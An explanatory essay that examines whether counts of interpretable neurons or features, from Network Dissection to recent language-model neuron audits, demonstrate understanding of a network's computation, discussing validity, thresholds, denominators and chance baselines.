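# Whether a count of interpretable units shows that a neural network's computation is understood

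## What is counted and what the count is supposed to show

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good enough. People design the procedure but do not write the weights, and they usually cannot say how the finished network gets from its input to its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the field of interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers in the field often report progress as a count. They examine a network's internal parts one by one, note which match something people have a name for, and publish the total or the percentage.

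Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made this kind of count standard for image-recognition networks. They counted how many different visual concepts, such as lamps or wheels, the parts of each network matched, and called this number interpretability. Of the four network designs they ranked by it, ResNet came first and the older AlexNet last. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate is in dispute. On 28 November, the group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenged the broader case for clean neurons and announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

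Neither number alone shows that people now understand how the network works, or 90% of how it works, though readers will be tempted to conclude this. That conclusion depends on several further facts, few of which the count establishes.

### Units, activations and features

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that on, until the last layer gives the answer, which may be a category for a photograph or a probability for every possible next word. In the simplest design, a neuron produces one number in such a list. It multiplies each incoming number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function σ:

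a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation on that input. Image networks like those Bau and colleagues studied apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so each channel produces a map of activations. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B puts one weighted sum through a fixed function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs can go with different inputs. "Unit" here means any internal part that gives one number, or one map of numbers, per input.

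Researchers can also count weighted combinations of neurons. Such a combination gives one number per input, as a single neuron does, and may match a concept better. To look for these combinations, researchers train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a learned feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model and for the thing in the world that it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Below, "feature" refers only to something inside the model, and the thing it stands for is called a concept.

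Ordinary training reduces errors in a network's output. It doesn't push individual units to match English words, but some do. Bau and colleagues show that one unit in a network that classifies places picks out table lamps. Other units, called polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A well-known one in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A unit may also match no concept, either because it follows a pattern nobody has named or because its activation means something only in combination with the activations of other units.

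The best-known explanation of polysemantic units is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition* on networks small enough to follow completely. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons can store three features by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −½, an error that a later step removes by turning negative numbers into zero. This works as long as the features seldom occur together. But it makes individual neurons harder to interpret, because the first neuron has the value 1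 for one feature and −½ for both of the others.

Researchers observe polysemanticity, and superposition is one explanation for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the two. Cammarata accepts much of the observation but rejects superposition as the explanation. On this view, a neuron that looks like an arbitrary mixture usually began by detecting one thing and expanded from there. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

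This dispute determines which units are worth counting. If superposition is right, single neurons are the wrong units, and a low count of interpretable neurons is little evidence about the network. Counts of learned features also have a problem, because the number and fineness of the features depend on how the researcher trains the autoencoder, an effect known as feature splitting. The researcher therefore partly chooses the denominator of any percentage of features. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single true way to divide up a network. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

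Even with the unit settled, whether it represents "one thing" can depend on how it is judged. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that affects the model's answers to a question about a password-cracking tool and a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated roles if judged by its inputs, but one if judged by its effect, because both times it pushes the model towards the word "John" (the tool is John the Ripper). Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, acknowledge that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what one chooses to call a single concept.

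The 2017 and 2026 numbers also measure different things. Bau and colleagues counted concepts that had at least one matching unit, so ten airplane units add no more to a layer's score than one would. Cammarata's figure is a share of neuron poles, so all ten units would count toward it.

### Three things "understanding the computation" can mean

Suppose that the table-lamp unit belongs to a network that has just classified a photograph as a bedroom. Someone who claims to understand how the network did it may mean only that they can name its parts, such as a unit that responds to lamps and another that responds to beds. A count of interpretable units measures this ability, or something close to it. Philosophers of science would not call the result an explanation of how anything works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) includes taxonomies and patterns of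 correlation in its list of things that are not mechanisms, and a table of units with their matching concepts is a taxonomy built from correlations. Such a table can still be useful, since the periodic table is on the same list and contains information about how a great many mechanisms work.

Knowing how the parts produce the output is a larger achievement. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes, and most later definitions also emphasise organisation. For the bedroom photograph, a person would have to know which later units receive the lamp unit's activation, with what weights, and what happens when the bed unit is active too. On this view, a mechanism is also always the mechanism of some phenomenon, such as protein synthesis or, perhaps, the recognition of bedrooms. A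 percentage taken over a whole network is not tied to any particular behaviour, and until someone specifies the behaviour to be explained, we cannot tell which units are relevant.

Finally, a person who understands something may be able to say what would have happened if things had been different. Woodward (1997) held that a good explanation of any kind shows how the outcome would change if the conditions behind it changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) illustrates the idea with the electric field around a long charged wire. The formula relates the field's strength to the charge density and the distance from the wire, so we can use it to work out what a denser charge would do. It leaves out the wire's colour because repainting the wire would not change the field. Somebody who understands the bedroom verdict in this sense can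 say whether the network would still reach it if the lamp were removed from the picture, or if the lamp unit's activation were zero.

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A randomised trial can establish that a drug brings recovery without showing how it works. Likewise, an experimenter can switch a unit off, see the verdict change, and still not know how the unit had its effect. Prediction alone can require even less understanding. A barometer predicts storms without explaining them, and a person who has watched a network long enough may guess its outputs well while knowing nothing about its parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) excludes such guesswork by defining understanding of a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs,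 or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. A list of labels alone falls far short of this demanding standard.

### When one quantity can stand in for another

Understanding is what social scientists call a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, we cannot measure directly. Researchers measure something else and argue that it tracks the construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that researchers need such an argument whenever they interpret a test as a measure of an attribute that is not "operationally defined", that is, defined by the measuring procedure itself.

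The condition applies to Network Dissection, in which Bau and colleagues define interpretability operationally as the alignment of single units with a set of concepts that people recognise. The count needs little defence as a measure of alignment, but taking it as a measure of how well people understand the network requires an argument.

A good proxy has a traceable connection to its target. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where the target is clearly specified and the photographs have a defensible connection to it. It also holds that validity applies to a particular claim and use. So a count might be a fair guide to which of two layers is easier to browse but a poor guide to whether a model is safe to deploy.

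One standard test of a proxy is whether it covers the whole construct or only the part that is easy to measure; *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this content validity. Counts of named units almost inevitably do poorly on this test, because they can include only units that match concepts people already have words for. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from their labelled images. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small model that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) by a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and no list of everyday concepts would have revealed it.

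A valid measure should also agree with other measures of the same thing and should not change with irrelevant factors. The agreement should not come from a shared bias. For example, two counts may match only because they rely on the same set of labelled images or on the same language model to write the labels.

An argument in Network Dissection shows that the count of interpretable units can change while the network's computation stays the same. A network can be written as g(f(x)), where f produces the activations of one layer and g does the rest. Suppose we replace f(x) with Qf(x), where Q is a rotation that mixes all the layer's units, and replace g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which first undoes the rotation. The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input. Yet when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer in this way, its units matched far fewer concepts. They concluded that interpretability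 is separate from the power to tell categories apart and that researchers must measure it separately. A person who fully understood the original network and knew Q would understand the rotated one just as well, despite its low score. The count therefore measures how well the network's units match concepts we have words for, which affects how hard the network is to understand, but not how much of it anyone has understood.

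### The premises between the count and the conclusion

To get from "many units match concepts" to "we understand the computation", a reader has to accept all of the following.

1. The count beats chance. The same procedure finds clearly fewer matches in something that has learned nothing, such as an untrained network.
2. The labels are true of the units. A unit labelled "lamp" responds to lamps in general, including lamps outside the examples that suggested the label, and does not respond just as readily to much else.
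3. The network uses the units. Later layers depend on the lamp unit's activation, and for something to do with lamps.
4. The labelled units cover most of the computation, so that whatever remains has little effect on the output.
5. Somebody can explain how the units combine to produce the output.
6. The resulting account supports prediction: it gives correct answers about new inputs and about changes to the units.

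Beating chance and having true labels are enough for naming a network's parts, but readers easily miss that this doesn't show the network uses those parts. The philosopher of science Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two requirements for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction. For example, a part that represents addition is active whenever the network adds, and without it the network fails at sums it could do before. Freiesleben objects that Network Dissection tests only the first requirement, because it matches activations to labelled regions.

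Coverage is also easy to misread because the labelled units may account for only a small share of the computation. If 90 units in 100 have labels but the other ten have most of the effect on the output, the labels describe the smaller part of the computation. Shortfalls also accumulate. In a hypothetical network of 100 units, 90 have labels, 80% of those labels are right, and the network uses 70% of the correctly labelled units as their labels suggest. That leaves about 50 units whose labels are right and match how the network uses them, and how those units work together is still unexplained.

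Prediction is included as a premise because it checks the others, though one could object that it is very nearly the conclusion under Sharkey and colleagues' definition. An explanation of how the units combine may be coherent and still be wrong about the network, and failed predictions would reveal the error. The requirements are also weaker for narrower questions. Someone who wants to know how a model handles one narrow kind of input needs coverage only of that behaviour, not a figure for the whole network.

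Researchers who publish counts tend to claim less for them than their readers do. Bau and colleagues state that their measure does not gauge how well a network tells categories apart, and that it is only as good as the underlying data set. They suggest that where a network has separated its concepts cleanly, reading them off is "one possible path for understanding its mechanisms". Tigges and colleagues state that their results do not show that every neuron means one thing. Cammarata's essay makes the boldest claim of these texts, that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters. But Cammarata explains in a long note that the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what one regards as one thing, and that any single score is only "a broad pointer" to a network's condition. Cammarata had at one point removed the number, but restored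 it because early reviewers felt unanchored without one.

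## How interpretable units are counted

To count interpretable units, a researcher has to choose which inputs to show the network, how to record each unit's responses, and which responses count as interpretable. These choices vary so much between studies that similar networks can have very different percentages of interpretable units. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues fixed their choices in advance and applied them to every network they tested.

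### Network Dissection, step by step

The inputs come from Broden, a data set that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections of labelled images. The labels name scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of them mark individual pixels, and one pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for a pixel on the leg of a black cat. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, gives the total as 1,197 concepts, although the sizes it lists for the six categories add up to 1,376.

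The researchers run every image through the finished network and record each unit's map of activations. For each unit *k* they find the level T that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

The unit counts as "on" wherever its activation is above this level. A late layer's map is much coarser than the image, so they first enlarge it to the image's size, interpolating between the values. This gives a set of "on" locations, Mₖ, for each image, which they compare with the set of locations that have the label for concept *c*, L_c:

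IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|

The numerator is the number of locations in both sets, and the denominator is the number in either. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as *c*. If the result is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. A unit that scores above 0.04 for several concepts keeps only the highest-scoring label. A layer's number of unique detectors is the number of different labels its units have.

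Suppose the images contain 1,000,000 locations. With the 0.5% cut, a unit is on at 5,000 of them. Lamps occupy 20,000 locations, and the unit is on at 1,000 of these. The two sets together cover 5,000 + 20,000 − 1,000 = 24,000 locations, so the IoU is 1,000/24,000, or about 0.042. The unit therefore counts as a lamp detector, though only 20% of its responses fall on lamps and it responds to only 5% of the lamp area.

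Freiesleben objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that Bau and colleagues do not justify it. Even the best of their example units reach an IoU of only about 30%. The low threshold is partly defensible, because the unit is on at only 5,000 locations. Its IoU for lamps could not exceed 5,000/20,000, or 0.25, even if every response fell on a lamp, and its score of 0.042 is about a sixth of that maximum. Lamps also occupy only 2% of the locations but account for 20% of the unit's strongest responses, ten times the share expected by chance. But the other 4,000 of its 5,000 strongest responses are to something else, which the label "lamp" does not indicate.

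The threshold is also stricter for concepts that cover more of the pictures. If a concept covers 0.1% of the locations, a unit can pass with about 5% of its responses on that concept. Lamps cover 2% of the locations, so a unit needs about 19% of its responses on lamps. For a concept that covers 10%, it needs about 81%, and no unit can pass for a concept that covers more than an eighth of the locations. The count therefore depends partly on how much of the pictures each concept fills.

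### What moves the total

Bau and colleagues found that using a different threshold changes the number of detectors in each network but not the order of the networks. The choice of 0.04 therefore matters little for ranking networks but a great deal for measuring what share of a layer's units have a label.

ResNet has the most unique detectors, but VGG came first when Zhou and colleagues divided each total by the number of units in the layer. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units and that of VGG-16 has 512, so ResNet has four times as many chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues prefer the undivided total because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts. The total is a sensible way to compare which concepts layers distinguish, but it doesn't measure what share of a layer's units people can label.

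According to Freiesleben's figures, only a small fraction of ResNet's units have an IoU above 0.04 with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts in Broden match any unit. Up to 37 units match the single concept "airplane". ResNet can still rank first because the ranking counts each new concept a network matches, however many of its units have no label.

Widening a layer can also raise the total. Bau and colleagues took AlexNet, removed the fully connected layers near its output and tripled the last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768. The new network was half a percentage point less accurate at classifying places but had many more unique detectors. Width may not explain all of this increase, because they also changed the layers that follow. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not raise the number significantly. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet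 may have reached the limit of its capacity to separate concepts, or that only a limited number of separate concepts help in recognising scenes. Since the total hardly changed between 768 and 2,048 units, interpretability measured as the ratio of unique detectors to units would have fallen by more than half.

The count also depends on the list of concepts. Networks trained to classify places had more unique detectors than networks trained to classify objects on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Bau and colleagues attribute this to scenes containing many objects, so that detecting objects helps a network classify scenes. The list of concepts may also contribute to the difference. ImageNet has many separate classes for breeds of dog, and units that tell breeds apart would all get the single label "dog" if Broden has no finer one.

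### People as judges, and a substitute for people

People can also describe units in their own words instead of using a fixed vocabulary. For AlexNet trained on places, Zhou and colleagues used short phrases that raters had written after looking at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit. Other raters then judged whether each phrase was valid. By this standard, 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (76%) and 57 of the 96 in the first (59%) were interpretable.

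Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, scored units without naming them. They showed people nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Participants then picked which of two new images activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. The experiment covered 767 randomly selected units in nine image models and had more than 1,900 participants.

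When the examples were natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier, and the most recent ones, ConvNeXt and ViT, were harder. In this test, the two new images were the most extreme in the data set. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated it for two of the models with less extreme images, beginning with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and participants' accuracy dropped sharply. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the repeat. Participants had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, which helped them much less in predicting its ordinary behaviour.

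The test is too expensive to run on whole networks, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look. For each new image the program computes Δ, its average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The estimated chance of a correct choice is

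p = S(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ belongs to the image that really activates the unit more, Δ₋ belongs to the other one, and S is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They set the constant α using 5% of the units that people had already rated. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

This automatic score correlates with the human results at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. Noise in the human answers limits any measure's correlation across units to about 0.82. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tested the score on units that nobody had rated. New participants found units with very high scores easier than random units, and units with very low scores harder. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. Wider layers tended to score higher, and models that classify images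 more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5.

GoogLeNet ranked first among the 835 networks that Zimmermann and colleagues tested, but third of four in Bau and colleagues' Network Dissection, behind ResNet and VGG. The rankings can differ because Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that units match in one late layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues average how recognisable each unit's strongest images are across nearly all layers. A network with a few hundred well-matched units and many obscure ones can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The human and automatic versions of the image test agree, which is evidence that the program is a good substitute for people. But because both versions use the same task, their agreement is not evidence that the task measures interpretability in general.

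### Descriptions, rubrics and audits in language models

Researchers who study language models seldom have a dataset like Broden, which labels every location. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons in an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages annotated with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description, such as "this neuron activates for military related words" (an example from *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). A simulator given only the description and a passage then predicted the neuron's activation on each word, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real values.

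Turning such scores into a count requires a pass mark. About 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, where the description accounts for roughly half of the variation in activation. The test passages for this figure included some chosen because the neuron responded strongly to them. On randomly chosen passages alone, only about 0.2% passed. Cammarata, who started the project, describes the 1.7% as the result of the project's most generous measure.

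*Understanding Large Language Models* describes another method from 2023, which summarises the word sequences that activate each neuron as a graph. The graphs predicted neurons' activations well in early layers but less accurately in later ones, so the percentage of interpretable neurons in an early layer would overstate the percentage for the whole model.

Bricken and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a 14-point rubric to judge neurons in a small one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0, which, as Cammarata explains, means that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Because the rubric gives partial credit, it can distinguish a vague pattern from a precise one. It gives a percentage of interpretable neurons only if someone decides how many points are enough.

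A high average can also come from scoring only promising units. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.829 for 430 neurons in image networks. For each neuron, a language model wrote one sentence to describe the 20 images that produced the strongest responses, and the score is the proportion of those images that fit the sentence. But the researchers had first ranked the neurons by how similar these images were to one another, and they scored only the top 20 neurons in each layer. The mean therefore describes only the most promising neurons and can't be used as the share of the whole network that is interpretable.

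Cammarata's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which sort neuron poles by how many jobs they have. The 90% with one main job often have small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them. They group a neuron's activity by its computational function (what drives the neuron, and what later parts of the model do with its output) and call each group a mode. Most of the neurons had only one mode or one that far outweighed the rest.

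Shone and Dunlap instead looked for occasions on which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the model's output at the same time, and found this in about 1% or less of the occasions they sampled. Because the percentage counts occasions rather than neurons, a neuron that contributes one concept in one passage and an unrelated concept in the next would not count toward it.

### How far down to look, and what to divide by

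Most of these methods examine only a unit's strongest responses, but their cutoffs differ. Network Dissection keeps the top 0.5% of positions. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. In Cammarata's examples, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with Trump, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these neurons have one job or several depends on whether the auditor includes the weak responses. Cammarata examined small samples of neurons more closely and, considering only strong activations, found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures, which is a looser condition than having one main job.

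The threshold can be a percentile or a fraction of the unit's strongest activation, and the two may make the same neuron look very different. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to a rare name that appears once in every 100,000 words. The top 1% of its activations would cover 1,000 of those words, and 999 of them would not be the name. A threshold at half the neuron's maximum might leave only the name. Cammarata is somewhat opposed to standardising across neurons and would rather trust the range each neuron has learned. That avoids penalising rare but specific neurons, but it makes the results harder to compare.

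Counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately changes the denominator from neurons to poles. If 90% of poles have one main job, the share of neurons with two such poles is between 80%, if every unclear pole is in a different neuron, and 90%, if the unclear poles come in pairs. Even these neurons may have a different job for each sign, so "90% of poles" doesn't mean that 90% of neurons do one thing.

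The auditor also has to decide what counts as "one thing". Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages. *NeuronScope* (2026) deliberately splits each neuron's description into separate clusters of meaning, and a version of the method found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Cammarata might call some of those clusters offshoots of one job, in which case the same neuron could count as having five meanings or one.

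With learned features, the denominator can vary widely. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries with anything from 512 to 131,072 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes. Some features in the larger ones carried information that the smaller ones had missed, while others were versions of features that the smaller ones already had. A further autoencoder could also break features into parts. It split a feature for Einstein, for example, into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

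Splitting features can raise the percentage that are interpretable without making anything clearer. For example, people might be able to interpret 600 of the 1,000 features in a dictionary. If 100 of those 600 each split into ten narrower, interpretable features in a larger dictionary, and the rest stay the same, then 1,500 of 1,900 features are interpretable. The share has risen from 60% to 79%, but the same 400 features are still obscure.

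### From 1.7% to 90%

The published studies differ in almost every respect, so the apparent rise from almost no neurons understood in 2023 to nearly all of them in 2026 may not show how much researchers' understanding has improved.

| | Bills and colleagues, 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | a small one-layer model | Qwen3-32B |
| What is judged | neurons | neurons | neuron poles |
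| Criterion | a description predicts activations with a score above 0.7 | points on a rubric, with no pass mark | one main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Result | about 1.7% pass | median of 0 out of 14 | about 90% |

Part of the increase may come from the models. Cammarata argues that changes in network design, made to help deep layers learn, also made neurons easier to interpret. Early work found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1. After changes to the design, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could easily interpret 99–100% of them. The comparison is nearly controlled, but Cammarata also says that weak tools had made the original network look less interpretable than it was.

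Better tools must also account for some of it. One of Cammarata's tools assigned unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". A tool with this fault undercounts neurons that have a single function. GPT-4 could easily have made similar mistakes in 2023, when it wrote descriptions from a limited set of passages.

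The change of criterion could be just as important. To pass in 2023, a description had to predict how strongly a neuron responds from word to word, including where it responds weakly. A description could identify the neuron's main function correctly and still fail. In 2026, identifying the main function is enough, even if the neuron also has related secondary functions. *NeuronScope* also used recent models and AI agents, and its five clusters per neuron show that these don't automatically produce a figure like 90%.

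Separating the three influences would require scoring Qwen3-32B by the 2023 procedure and auditing GPT-2 by the 2026 one. Without those results, the rise from 1.7% to 90% can't be used to measure progress. It could reflect either a large improvement in the models or a modest one that looks larger because the later question was more lenient.

### What a well-specified count states

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, November 2026) sets out what a reading of a model's neurons must state before it counts as a measurement. A neuron's response to a concept varies between inputs, so any reading is an average over a population of inputs the researcher chose. Wilam asks researchers to declare that population and to express the result in units of how much it varies when they redraw the inputs. They should also show through prior checks that the numbers come from the model's response and not from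 the inputs or the arithmetic alone. Anyone comparing stages of training also needs to state the smallest change the method can detect.

Wilam applied this to Python code and the language model OpenCoder-1.5B. To find out which neurons respond to a *for* loop, Wilam generates one set of prompts that contain such loops and another in which the word "for" appears in some other role, such as in a comment. A third set of ordinary code supplies each neuron's usual average μ and usual spread *s* at that kind of position. Every activation *a* becomes z = (a − μ)/s, and the neuron's entry in the profile is

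mean of z with the loop − mean of z with the word in another role

For example, if a neuron's average response is 1.5 in loops and 0.5 when the word appears in a comment, the difference is 1. If the neuron's usual spread is 0.5, its entry is 2, because the difference is twice the spread.

Wilam then generates the prompts a second time, with different surroundings, and measures how far the profile moves. There are nine checks in all, and two of them decide whether a profile can be read. The profile must be clearly stronger than what remains when the researcher shuffles the labels of the two sets, and stronger than the difference between two halves of a single set. Of 188 Python constructs, 19 failed at least one of these two checks. Another check shows why the researcher needs to declare the population. When Wilam changed the proportions of the surrounding code, the profiles typically moved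 2.34 times as far as they did between the two sets of prompts.

The method names the 5% of neurons with the largest entries as the carriers of a construct, so their number is fixed in advance and is not a count of interpretable neurons. But its requirements apply equally well to counts. A well-specified count might read like this, with invented numbers: "Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 90 had an IoU above 0.04, matching 60 of 1,197 concepts. We used the top 0.5% of each unit's activations on the Broden images. Repeated samples of images gave between 84 and 95 units at this threshold. At a threshold of 0.06, 50 units passed." A reader could tell from this what the researchers had counted, what they had divided by and whether a difference of five units was meaningful.

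Network Dissection comes close to this standard. Bau and colleagues specify the images, the concepts, the cut and the threshold. They also retrained AlexNet from three other random starting points and got similar numbers of detectors. Cammarata's estimate specifies the model and the unit but leaves the criterion partly to judgement. Cammarata doesn't give the percentage at each setting of the thresholds, so a reader can't tell whether a stricter auditor would have found 85% or 40%.

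## Comparing the count with chance

A researcher can learn little from even a fully specified count, because the same procedure might give almost as high a count where there is nothing to find. Network Dissection compares each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with each of 1,197 concepts, which makes 306,432 comparisons. If an unrelated unit and concept had a one-in-10,000 chance of passing the threshold, about 30 pairs would pass by luck.

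*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known case of this error. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

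To compare a count with chance, researchers can repeat the whole procedure on a baseline, which is something known to lack the property in question. They have made baselines by scrambling the units of a trained layer, the weights of the network, or the parts of a sparse autoencoder. The original count may exceed the count from one baseline but not from another.

### Random mixtures of the same units

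The information in a trained layer might be spread so evenly that almost any weighted sum of its units would match some concept. Bau and colleagues cite a 2013 finding that single units in the higher layers were no more interpretable than random mixtures of those units. If that were true, we would learn little about a unit from its label, because a random mixture would match a concept just as often.

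To test this, Bau and colleagues used their rotation, which mixes a layer's units but leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose a layer has only two units, one with an activation *l* that follows lamps and one with an activation *b* that follows beds. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

r₁ = (l + b)/√2 and r₂ = (b − l)/√2

The new unit r₁ responds to both lamps and beds, while r₂ rises with beds and falls with lamps, so neither detects lamps or beds well. But the rotation loses no information, because (r₁ − r₂)/√2 equals *l* and (r₁ + r₂)/√2 equals *b*. For AlexNet, Bau and colleagues drew a rotation at random from all possible rotations of 256 units, so each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones.

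The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. When Bau and colleagues rotated the layer gradually, the count fell as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both. When they retrained the layers above the rotation from scratch, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones.

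The 80% drop shows that the layer's own units match concepts much better than arbitrary directions do. The remaining 20% is roughly what the procedure finds in arbitrary mixtures of units. If a layer has 60 unique detectors and its rotated version has 12, the baseline for the 60 is 12 rather than zero.

The 2013 finding may have been different because of how people judged the units. Zhou and colleagues found a random mixture whose strongest images consistently showed heads, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than the best single unit's. Someone who looked only at the strongest images could easily have thought the two equally good.

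On their project page, Bau and colleagues also treat the interpretable units as evidence that the network breaks its task into intermediate concepts. The rotation doesn't establish this, because it doesn't test whether later layers use a lamp unit for anything to do with lamps. It also can't show that training caused the units' alignment, since both versions of the layer come from a trained network.

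Something like a rotation may also arise on its own during training. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. This network had significantly fewer detectors than the ordinary version but was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). They guess that the rescaling makes it easier for the network to mix its units as it learns.

The same test would suit Cammarata's 90% estimate for neuron poles. An auditor would apply the same rules to poles and to random mixtures of neurons, without knowing which were which. The 90% would be striking if 20% of the mixtures seemed to have one main job, but if 80% did, most of the 90% would come from lenient rules.

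Rotating the activations is of little use for testing features learned by a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder isn't tied to the original units, so if researchers retrain it on the rotated activations, it can learn much the same features in rotated form.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has the same architecture as a trained one and can process the same inputs, but whatever the procedure finds in it can't be the result of learning. Bau and colleagues included an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they dissected.

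Partly trained networks are also useful for comparison, and they show that some counts change much more with training than others. MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Bau and colleagues worked, published dissections of a 256-unit layer at different stages of training. After about 12,000 training steps, 88 units passed the threshold and matched 29 concepts. At a late stage, 99 units passed and matched 61 concepts. The share of units with a label rose only from 34% to 39%, while the number of different concepts more than doubled, so a researcher who reported only the share would have missed most of what the layer gained from training.

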